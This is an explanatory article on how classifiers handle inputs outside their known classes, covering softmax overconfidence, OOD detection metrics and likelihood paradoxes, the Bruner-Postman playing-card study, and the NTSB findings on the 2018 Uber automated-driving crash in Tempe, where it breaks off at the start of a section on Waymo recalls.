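# How AI systems should handle inputs and objects they cannot classify

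## What does it mean that a system cannot classify an input?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a sentence, to one category on a fixed list. Its developers choose these categories, called the known classes, and train the program on examples that people have labelled. In use, the program also receives inputs that belong to none of the known classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Unless its developers have provided for such pictures, the program labels each selfie as a dish.

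Most classifiers rely on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, which is that the inputs received in use come from the same source as the training data. Inputs from that source are called in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The assumption often fails, in several ways that call for different responses.

### From input to label

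In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image network on only three classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then gave it pictures of dogs. If we add a blurred photograph of a cat and a scanned page of text to the test pictures, the example covers the main cases.

The network works in stages. Its earlier layers convert the pixels into features, a list of numbers that represents the image. The last layer combines the features into logits, which are raw scores, one for each known class. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities:

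pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The program returns the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program gives a dog logits of 4.0 for cat, 0.5 for airplane and 1.0 for truck. The exponentials are 54.60, 1.65 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 58.97, gives probabilities of 0.926, 0.028 and 0.046. The output is "cat", with a confidence of about 93%.

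The three probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows, and the program always returns one of the three names, even if equal logits give each class one third. The dog is unclassifiable because its class is not on the list, and the output does not show this. Ordinary uncertainty is different, because it can arise even when the right classes are on the list. A photograph of a cat asleep on a truck, for example, might split the probability evenly between "cat" and "truck", whereas the dog above received 93% for a class it does not belong to.

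### Presence, kind and relevance

People discussing "unknown objects" tend to conflate three questions: whether something is there, what kind of thing it is, and whether it matters for the task.

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category without checking whether it contains an object, so even a photograph of empty sky is labeled a cat, an airplane or a truck. A range sensor on a car, by contrast, can register a solid body ahead even if no category fits it. Engineers use the term class-agnostic detection for finding that an object is present, and where, without identifying its kind.

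Relevance is the hardest of the three to define because it depends on what the system is for. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) raises the question of whether a noticeable change in the world is a novelty if it leaves an agent's performance unchanged. The framework uses one set of functions to measure how much something differs from past experience, both in the world and in the agent's observations, and another to measure regret, which is roughly the harm to task performance. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) applies this framework to software that transcribes manuscripts. New characters, writers and page backgrounds are all novelties in the world, but they need not harm transcription equally. An unfamiliar background may do no harm, while a character outside the label set has no correct transcription. The paper reserves the term "nuisance novelty" for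 cases where regret measured in the world differs significantly from regret measured in the agent's observations.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) goes further and drops newness from the definition. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model's output is correct, and the ideal monitor flags everything outside that set. Such a monitor would flag the dog, since no available label is right for it, and a sharp cat that the classifier had labelled a truck. It would pass the blurred cat if the classifier still returned "cat". This definition comes closer to what a user cares about, but it depends on the particular network. Retraining the classifier changes its scope, whereas "cat", "airplane" and "truck" are wrong labels for a dog whichever network is used.

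### Semantic and covariate shift

The dog and the blurred cat both differ from the training pictures, but they call for opposite responses. The dog is a case of semantic shift, in which an input belongs to no known class, so a good system declines to name it. The blurred cat is a case of covariate shift, in which noise, weather or another camera changes an input's appearance but the correct label is still on the list, so a good system still calls it a cat. The page of text involves both shifts, since it belongs to no known class and also looks unfamiliar.

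*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test suite, distinguishes two settings. Standard tests mix ordinary known inputs with inputs of unknown classes. "Full-spectrum" tests also count covariate-shifted pictures as known, so a detector loses marks for rejecting them. All the methods tested performed markedly worse in the full-spectrum setting.

Formal definitions of semantic shift are less settled than the examples suggest. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation of label to input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For semantic shift, Yang and colleagues require a change in the distribution of labels, P(Y), which they note also changes P(X). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) instead requires a change in the relation between input and label, whether or not P(X) changes. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution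 Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, require that P(X) stay the same. Taken literally, their condition excludes the dog example, because pictures of dogs change the inputs. It fits a company that keeps the same photographs but reclassifies pickups as cars. The experiments of Wang and colleagues nevertheless use unseen classes, as nearly everyone's do, so in practice semantic shift means that the right label is not on the list.

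Researchers also disagree about where the blurred cat belongs. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes some studies that count all covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, others that count them all as OOD, and more recent ones that sort them case by case. Part of the disagreement is about what the system is for. Yang and colleagues point out that a hospital may want a diagnostic model to refuse any image that deviates from its training data, even if the image shows a disease the model covers. But refusing every blurred cat would be a defect in a photo album.

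### Near and far novelty

For this classifier, the dog is a near case of an input of unknown class, and the page of text is a far one. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues take near cases from two other collections of object photographs and use handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far cases.

Papers differ in how they separate near inputs from far ones. In the first version of the suite, *OpenOOD* (2022), near inputs differ from the training data only in class, while far inputs also differ visibly in style. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds an "adjacent" category for inputs that overlap as much as possible with the known data, such as the same face with an expression that is not among the known ones. For ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand very diverse classes, Zhang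 and colleagues found no clear way to rank unknown classes by meaning, and instead grouped the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. The claim that near inputs are harder to detect is therefore an empirical result for CIFAR-10 but partly true by definition for ImageNet.

### Neighbouring fields

Several research communities have worked on versions of this problem, often separately. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Yang and colleagues grouped five fields under the name "generalized out-of-distribution detection". They sort the fields by whether the shift to be detected is semantic or covariate, whether the known data form one class or several,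 whether the system must also label known inputs correctly, and whether it sees all the data at once or trains before it receives new inputs.

| Field | What it looks for | Must it also label known inputs? | Typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Departures from a defined normal state, in look or in kind | No | Defects on one industrial product |
| Novelty detection | Inputs of no training class, often as material for further learning | No | Train on six handwritten digits, test on the other four |
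| Open-set recognition | Inputs of no known class | Yes | The same split, with accuracy on the six digits also measured |
| OOD detection | Inputs from another source, in practice mostly of no known class | Yes | Train on CIFAR-10, mix in house numbers |
| Outlier detection | Members of a given collection that differ from the majority | No | Find stray digits in a collection of one digit |

Open-set recognition and OOD detection differ mainly in how researchers build their tests. Open-set researchers split one dataset by class, while OOD researchers add a second dataset. Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's benchmarks and found that a method good at one task is usually good at the other. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) still distinguish the two in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, limiting open-set recognition to new classes within the same domain. They also distinguish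 two related tasks that concern in-distribution inputs: selective classification, in which a model withholds an answer when its confidence is too low, and misclassification detection, which aims to identify wrong answers.

Vision-language models have made these distinctions less clear. CLIP, the model that most of this work uses, compares an image with short texts and picks the closest, so a user can make a classifier by typing "cat", "airplane" and "truck". Such models were trained on an enormous range of pictures, so it makes little sense to define a new input as one that differs from their training data. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that an input now counts as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user typed, so a picture of a dog is OOD for this classifier until the user adds "dog".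 Miyai and colleagues also found no papers purely on open-set recognition that used these models at the leading conferences and journals by June 2024, and they conclude that OOD detection has absorbed that field.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) that vision-language models still rely on a closed list, made up of the class names typed in. They found that the models often misclassify objects missing from the list, and that adding more and more classes to it made performance worse.

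### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A system needs a rule in addition to its classifier to reject an input. The rule usually computes a novelty score, which is meant to be higher the less an input resembles the known classes, and flags the input as new if the score reaches a threshold. One simple score, equivalent to the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is one minus the softmax confidence. The dog with a confidence of 0.926 scores about 0.07.

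Ten invented inputs to the three-class classifier show how researchers grade such a score.

| Input | Status | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | known | 0.01 |
| Airplane | known | 0.02 |
| Cat | known | 0.05 |
| Dog | new, near | 0.07 |
| Second truck | known | 0.10 |
| Horse | new, near | 0.20 |
| Bus | new, near | 0.30 |
| Blurred cat | known | 0.40 |
| Page of text | new, far | 0.50 |
| Brick wall | new, far | 0.55 |

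With a threshold of 0.15, the system correctly rejects four of the five new inputs, but it accepts the fifth, the dog, and wrongly rejects the blurred cat. Raising the threshold to 0.45 makes it accept the blurred cat, but it then also wrongly accepts the horse and the bus. No threshold gives the right result for all ten inputs.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates new inputs from known ones without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen new input scores higher than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting half. Five new and five known inputs make 25 pairs. The dog scores higher than three known inputs, the horse and the bus higher than four each, and the page of text and the brick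 wall higher than all five. That is 21 pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two far inputs alone give an AUROC of 1.0, while the three near ones score higher in 11 pairs out of 15, which gives 0.73. In the real experiment with dogs, Li and colleagues obtained 0.537 from a score based on distances between features, barely better than guessing.

FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The threshold is set so that the system accepts 95% of known inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of new inputs it also accepts, so lower is better. With only five known inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be above the blurred cat's 0.40. The dog, the horse and the bus score below that threshold, so FPR@95 is three out of five, or 60%. If a sharp cat scoring 0.03 replaced the blurred one, FPR@95 would fall to 20% and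 AUROC would rise to 0.96. A single covariate-shifted input has this large an effect only in a tiny set, but in large sets too, known inputs that look odd raise the threshold, which lets the system accept more new inputs.

Published values of FPR@95 are not always comparable because papers differ on which inputs they treat as the positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses known inputs, which gives the definition above, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still follows that convention. Zhang and colleagues use new inputs. Their FPR@95 is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged as new when the threshold catches 95% of new ones, which is 40% on the ten inputs. AUROC is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show.

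Neither metric accounts for how rare new inputs are. In a stream of 10,000 inputs containing ten new ones, a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs would raise about 500 false alarms and at most ten correct ones, even with an FPR@95 of zero. Plain accuracy would be a worse metric, since a system that accepted every input in that stream would be 99.9% accurate.

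## Why does a classifier confidently name things it has never seen?

### The arithmetic of softmax

Suppose the three-class classifier receives another photograph of a dog and computes logits of 5 for cat, 1 for truck and 0 for airplane. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%.

These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. If we subtract 10 from each logit, we get −5, −9 and −10, but the probabilities stay the same, because the subtraction multiplies every exponential by the same factor and the division cancels it. If a logit measures the evidence for a class, the new logits mean there is little evidence for any of the three classes, yet the classifier still returns "cat" at 97.6%. That figure is a conditional probability, an estimate of how likely the picture is to show a cat given that it shows a cat, a truck or an airplane. *Evidence-Guided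 Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score, which ranks the known classes against each other without testing whether any of them fits.

Training widens the gaps between logits. The usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the network assigns "cat" a probability of 97.6% for a picture of a cat, the loss is 0.025. At 99.96%, the loss is 0.0004, so training favours larger gaps even after the label is right. Every training picture belongs to a known class, so training never penalises the network for confidently giving one of those labels to something outside them, such as a dog.

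On known classes, *ADS-C* (2026) reports that the median top probability of its CIFAR-10 classifiers exceeded 0.99999. High confidence does no harm when the label is correct, but a ten-class network in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had a mean confidence of 98.1% and labelled only 92.4% of the images correctly. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, writes that larger models and datasets reduce this mismatch but do not remove it.

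### Features that new objects share with known ones

Softmax forces the classifier to name something, but the dog's logit for cat is much higher than the other two because of the features the network learned. To separate cats from airplanes and trucks, a network can rely on fur, ears and legs, which dogs also have. Nothing in its training required it to learn features that separate cats from dogs. The last layer computes the logits only from the features, so a dog whose features match those of a cat gets a cat's logits.

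A network can confuse cats and dogs even when it has been trained on both. In *ShiftGuard*, where both were known classes, the two most frequent mistakes were labelling dogs as cats (67 images) and cats as dogs (66).

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, attribute overconfidence on unknown classes to this overlap in features. They point out that the overlap also undermines methods that measure how far an input's features are from the centre of each known class, since an unknown input may fall inside a dense region of known ones. This fits the near-chance result that Li and colleagues got when they used feature distances for dogs. Zhao and colleagues tried adding random noise to a network's parameters and measuring how much its average prediction changed. This measure separated known from unknown inputs in data without overlap, but much less well in data with overlap,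 so they added two more classifiers to handle the remaining cases. They tested the method on the public SCADA, GAS and ELECTRA datasets, so the results do not show how well it works on photographs.

Better features can make the problem worse. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, switching to features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, raised accuracy on known classes from 0.101 to 0.495. It also raised the rate at which the system accepted unknown inputs with high confidence, from 0.484 to 0.869. An accuracy of 0.495 is still low, so the size of the effect may be different for a strong classifier.

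### Far from the training data

An input unlike any training example can produce very unequal logits, and so high confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost any input x to a large family of networks, multiplying x by a large enough number α brings the softmax confidence in some class as close to 1 as we like. These networks use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, or a close variant called leaky ReLU. They may contain fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as max or average pooling.

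The proof rests on the fact that the network is linear in pieces. For a given input, each ReLU unit either passes on its number or outputs zero. The inputs that produce the same pattern of active and inactive units form a region, and within it the logit for class k follows a single formula with fixed weights vₖ and a fixed offset aₖ:

fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. As α grows, αx moves outward along a straight ray. The ray cannot return to a region it has left, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

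fₖ(αx) − fⱼ(αx) = α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

The first term grows in proportion to α, while the second stays constant. The confidence in the leading class equals 1 divided by (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes), so it approaches 1 as the gaps grow. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in the final region, since the gap between two such classes would stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

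Suppose that the dog picture already lies in its final region and all the offsets are zero. Doubling every pixel value makes the picture brighter but no more like a cat, yet it doubles the logits to 10, 2 and 0 and raises the confidence in "cat" from 97.6% to 99.96%. A second doubling raises it above 99.9999%. With nonzero offsets, the logits double only approximately. If the cat logit of 5 includes an offset of 1 and the truck logit of 1 an offset of 0.5, doubling the input gives logits of 9, 1.5 and 0, and a confidence of 99.93%.

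Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all logits by a constant, only delays this effect. With a constant of 2, the doubled picture's logits return to 5, 1 and 0, but doubling the picture again brings the confidence back to 99.96%.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range and α cannot grow forever. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was 8.1. When they forced the scaled pixels back into the valid range, 99.9% of the images still received confidence above 95%.

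Ordinary unfamiliar pictures produced a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on test pictures of its own classes, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give equal probabilities to noise images, including some they had altered to provoke high confidence. Its mean confidence fell to 0.263 on house numbers but was still 0.764 on CIFAR-100, and it was 0.745 on photographs of classrooms, compared with 0.738 before. They note that confidence is harder to reduce when the new images have a structure similar to the known ones. Training on noise therefore removes one source of overconfidence, but new images can still share features with the known classes.

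Some classifiers don't become more confident as inputs get farther from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example adds to the logits an amount that shrinks exponentially with its squared distance from the input. When the input is far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so a network with three classes gives each a probability of about one third.

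The theorem also does not cover many newer networks, because they include layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within a layer to a standard mean and spread and so makes the network no longer linear in pieces. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. In their experiments, small networks without the layer continued the trend at the edge of the training data indefinitely, while the outputs of networks with it soon levelled off. Their proof concerns networks that predict a number and train on squared error, so it does not directly apply to softmax classifiers. Even if it did, bounded logits would not guarantee low confidence, since logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 97.6%.

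### Low confidence and novelty

Low softmax confidence means that more than one known class plausibly fits the input, as with the cat asleep on a truck, whereas a novel input fits none of them, as with the dog.

Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) reports an experiment on data with a great deal of both. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, took arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs and did not distinguish them from known ones.

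Conversely, a measure of unfamiliarity is a weaker guide than confidence to a classifier's errors on known classes. *ShiftGuard* compared softmax confidence with a score based on feature distance for detecting these errors. Confidence ranked them better, and combining it with feature distance made the ranking worse. The result comes from a single run.

Softmax confidence still carries some information about novelty. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) found that it detects out-of-distribution inputs with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, well above chance, depending on the dataset and the network. The paper attributes this to biases in deeper networks that tend to lower confidence outside the training data. Hein and colleagues also found that average confidence on house numbers was high, but lower than on known classes.

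### Why modelling the data does not solve the problem

If a classifier names unfamiliar things because it only compares classes, a natural remedy is to model the inputs themselves. A density model learns how densely the training images populate different parts of the space of possible images. The system can then refuse to classify any input that has a low density, or likelihood, under the model. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994.

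Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with Glow, a normalizing flow. This type of model turns images into simple random noise by reversible steps and can compute their density exactly. They trained it on the object photographs of CIFAR-10 and then gave it pictures of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the house numbers had an average advantage of about 3,300 bits per picture. A rule that refused low-density inputs would therefore tend to reject CIFAR-10 pictures before house numbers, even though the model was trained on CIFAR-10.

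Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five separately trained Glow models did not change it. The effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the data. House-number pictures have roughly the same average pixel values as object photographs but vary less around them, so they lie near the middle of the distribution. For a simplified version of Glow, they derived an approximate formula in which the house numbers' advantage in likelihood is a weighted sum of the differences in variance between the two collections. These differences are positive in all three colour channels (12.3, 6.5 and 14.5) and the weights are squares, so the sum cannot be negative whatever the model learned. If this explanation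 is right, making pictures greyer should also raise their likelihood by reducing their variance, and it did. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all.

A model trained on objects does not generate house numbers, even though it gives them a higher density than objects. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by separating density from probability. Suppose the density is 0.99 over an interval of length 1 and 10 over another interval of length 0.001. The second interval has about ten times the density, but its probability is only 10 × 0.001, or 1%, so samples rarely come from it. Kamkari and colleagues argue that simple images occupy a similar region because they vary in fewer directions than complex ones. A model can therefore give them a high density while assigning almost no probability to the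 region around them. This also explains why new data get a higher density only when they are simpler than the training data. Kamkari and colleagues found the same behaviour in diffusion models, which many image generators use.

Other researchers emphasise how easily an image can be compressed. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) cites evidence that an image's likelihood correlates strongly with how much simple algorithms can compress it. *Resultant* (2024) objects that compressibility cannot explain failures where the known and new images are about equally complex, and calls the problem unresolved.

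*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) addresses the same failure in flow models. Kim's method compares each input with a stored set of known images and distorts it more the less it resembles them, which restores the expected order of likelihoods. The order stayed correct even when the flow model received only meaningless noise instead of the original picture. This suggests that most of the information about novelty comes from the comparison with stored images, and little from the flow model.

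### The playing-card experiment

People also fit unfamiliar things into familiar categories. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each, of which one to four had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. The experimenters showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, three times for 30, and so on up to a full second. After each exposure, the students reported everything they saw. The experimenters counted a card as recognised after two correct reports in a row.

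The students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds on average and altered cards at 114. They had recognised all the normal cards by 350 milliseconds, but still hadn't recognised about 10% of the altered ones after a second.

Bruner and Postman sorted the responses to altered cards into four types:

- Dominance: the student reported a normal card, for example calling the red six of spades a six of hearts. This occurred in 27 of the 28 students.
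- Compromise: the student reported something between the expected card and the real one, such as a purple six of spades. Half of the students did this with red spades or clubs, and 11% with black hearts or diamonds.
- Disruption: the student could no longer say what the card was, sometimes not even whether it was a card. This occurred in 16 students.
- Recognition: the student correctly described the altered card.

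It is uncertain whether people resist perceiving what they do not expect, as Bruner and Postman concluded. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. Horner and Tung found their results inconsistent with resistance to incongruities.

The dominance response most resembles the classifier's treatment of the dog. The student picks a familiar category that matches part of the evidence, often confidently, and seeing the card again may not correct the mistake. One student called the black three of hearts a three of spades 44 times in a row.

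The students' other responses have no counterpart in a plain softmax classifier. Some students sensed that something was wrong before they could say what it was, and others said that they did not know. A classifier with one output for each of the 52 normal cards cannot return "purple six of spades" or "I don't know". The altered cards were also new only as combinations, so the students could describe them correctly with words they already knew, such as "red", "six" and "spades". A classifier trained only on cats, airplanes and trucks, by contrast, has no label for a dog.

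The students also adapted during the experiment. On average, they needed 360 milliseconds to recognise their first altered card, 230 after seeing one, and 84 after seeing two or three. Bruner and Postman admit that their design does not fully separate this effect from practice with the apparatus, although practice on normal cards alone brought no improvement. A classifier whose parameters stay fixed after training does not adapt in this way, so it processes the hundredth dog the same way as the first.

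## What has happened when driving systems met things they could not identify?

A driving system uses the labels it gives objects to predict where they will move, and so to decide whether to brake. This process failed in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in unusual detail from the car's own data. More recent evidence comes from recalls by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Its recall reports are much less detailed, and only some describe a failure to recognise something.

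### The Tempe crash

A Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

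The system combined data from eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a goal typical of its class. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

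| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | No |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | No |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately static and along the left lane | No |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | No |
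| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static | Partly |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Fully |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Fully |

The car slowed slightly in the last seconds only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

Three design rules explain most of these predictions. Whenever an object's label changed, the system discarded its tracking history. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and assumed it would stay where it was. It also counted such an object as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

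At 5.2 seconds before impact, the lidar detected an unknown object. The system treated it as new, so it had no earlier positions from which to calculate a velocity, and it predicted that the object would stay where it was. A second later the label changed to "vehicle", and the system again had no history to use. By 3.9 seconds it had built up some history under that label. It combined this history with the goal it assumed a vehicle would have, and predicted that the object would move along the left lane, parallel to the car. The woman was walking across the lanes. Over the next second or so the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and after each switch the system again predicted that the object would stay still.

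The unknown label was only part of the problem. Even while the system consistently labeled her a "vehicle" or a "bicycle", it predicted that she was moving, but in the wrong direction.

At 1.5 seconds the system again labelled the object "other", and the object was now partly in the car's lane. The system planned to steer around it to the right. That plan made sense for a stationary object, but the woman was walking from left to right, so it would have turned the car the way she was heading. Within 0.3 seconds the system had changed the label back to "bicycle", her predicted path lay fully in the car's lane, and the car could no longer steer around her.

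The correct label might not have been enough either. The system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed velocity that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB attributes the failure to classify the woman to a design that made no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks. Her successive positions showed which way she was moving, however she was classified. A tracker can link detections by position and motion without a label, but this system discarded her earlier positions each time it changed its classification.

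### The one-second suppression of braking

The system defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of more than 5 m/s³.

In an emergency, Uber's system suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the system checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the operator took control, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had adopted this rule because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

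If the hazard remained after the one-second suppression ended, the system applied maximum braking only if this would avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the alert sounded.

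A rough estimate from the recorded speeds suggests that braking without the delay, within the system's own limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph only to the low or middle thirties. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The system needed roughly 40 metres to stop within its limits, partly because the limit on jerk meant that it took up to 1.4 seconds to reach full deceleration.

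Police calculated that the car itself could brake harder than this, at an average of 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², on that road. At that rate, it would stop in v²/2a = 19.3² / (2 × 9.0), or about 21 metres. Full braking would have made the impact much slower, but 21 metres is too close to 22 metres to conclude that it would have prevented the crash.

An earlier correct prediction would have made more difference. At 2.6 seconds, when the label first became "bicycle", the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within the system's limits. If the system had predicted then that the object would cross the car's lane, the car could have stopped in time within those limits.

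### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show at the time. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last glance there lasted from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

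An attentive operator could have seen the woman. Nothing blocked the view between them from the moment the system first detected her. In a test four days later, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph saw a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

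The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through its inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. As further contributing factors, it cited the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

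Uber had removed several safeguards or left them unused. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked the footage of this operator. It had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risks of testing on public roads.

Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product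 and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is probably optimistic. Even so, it suggests the woman might have survived despite the classification failure if Volvo's system had stayed on.

### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its system kept an object's tracking history when the label changed. It predicted paths from all the object's earlier positions as well as its class, and it treated crossing the road away from a crosswalk as one of a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber had also removed the one-second suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe.

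Uber also returned to two operators per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. It worked with Volvo to keep the factory collision warning and emergency braking active as a backup while its own system was driving.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, so this is weak evidence of how the change would work on faster roads.

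In a simulation of the crash using Uber's September 2018 software, the system classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, from 88 metres away. It predicted that she would cross, began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact, and avoided her. The new software also classified her correctly, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the tracking history alone would have helped.

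### Chains, floods and school buses

US rules require manufacturers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo writes its own recall reports, which are short and contain no second-by-second record of labels and predicted paths. Because Waymo owns the cars, it usually carries out a recall by updating their software or restricting where and when they drive.

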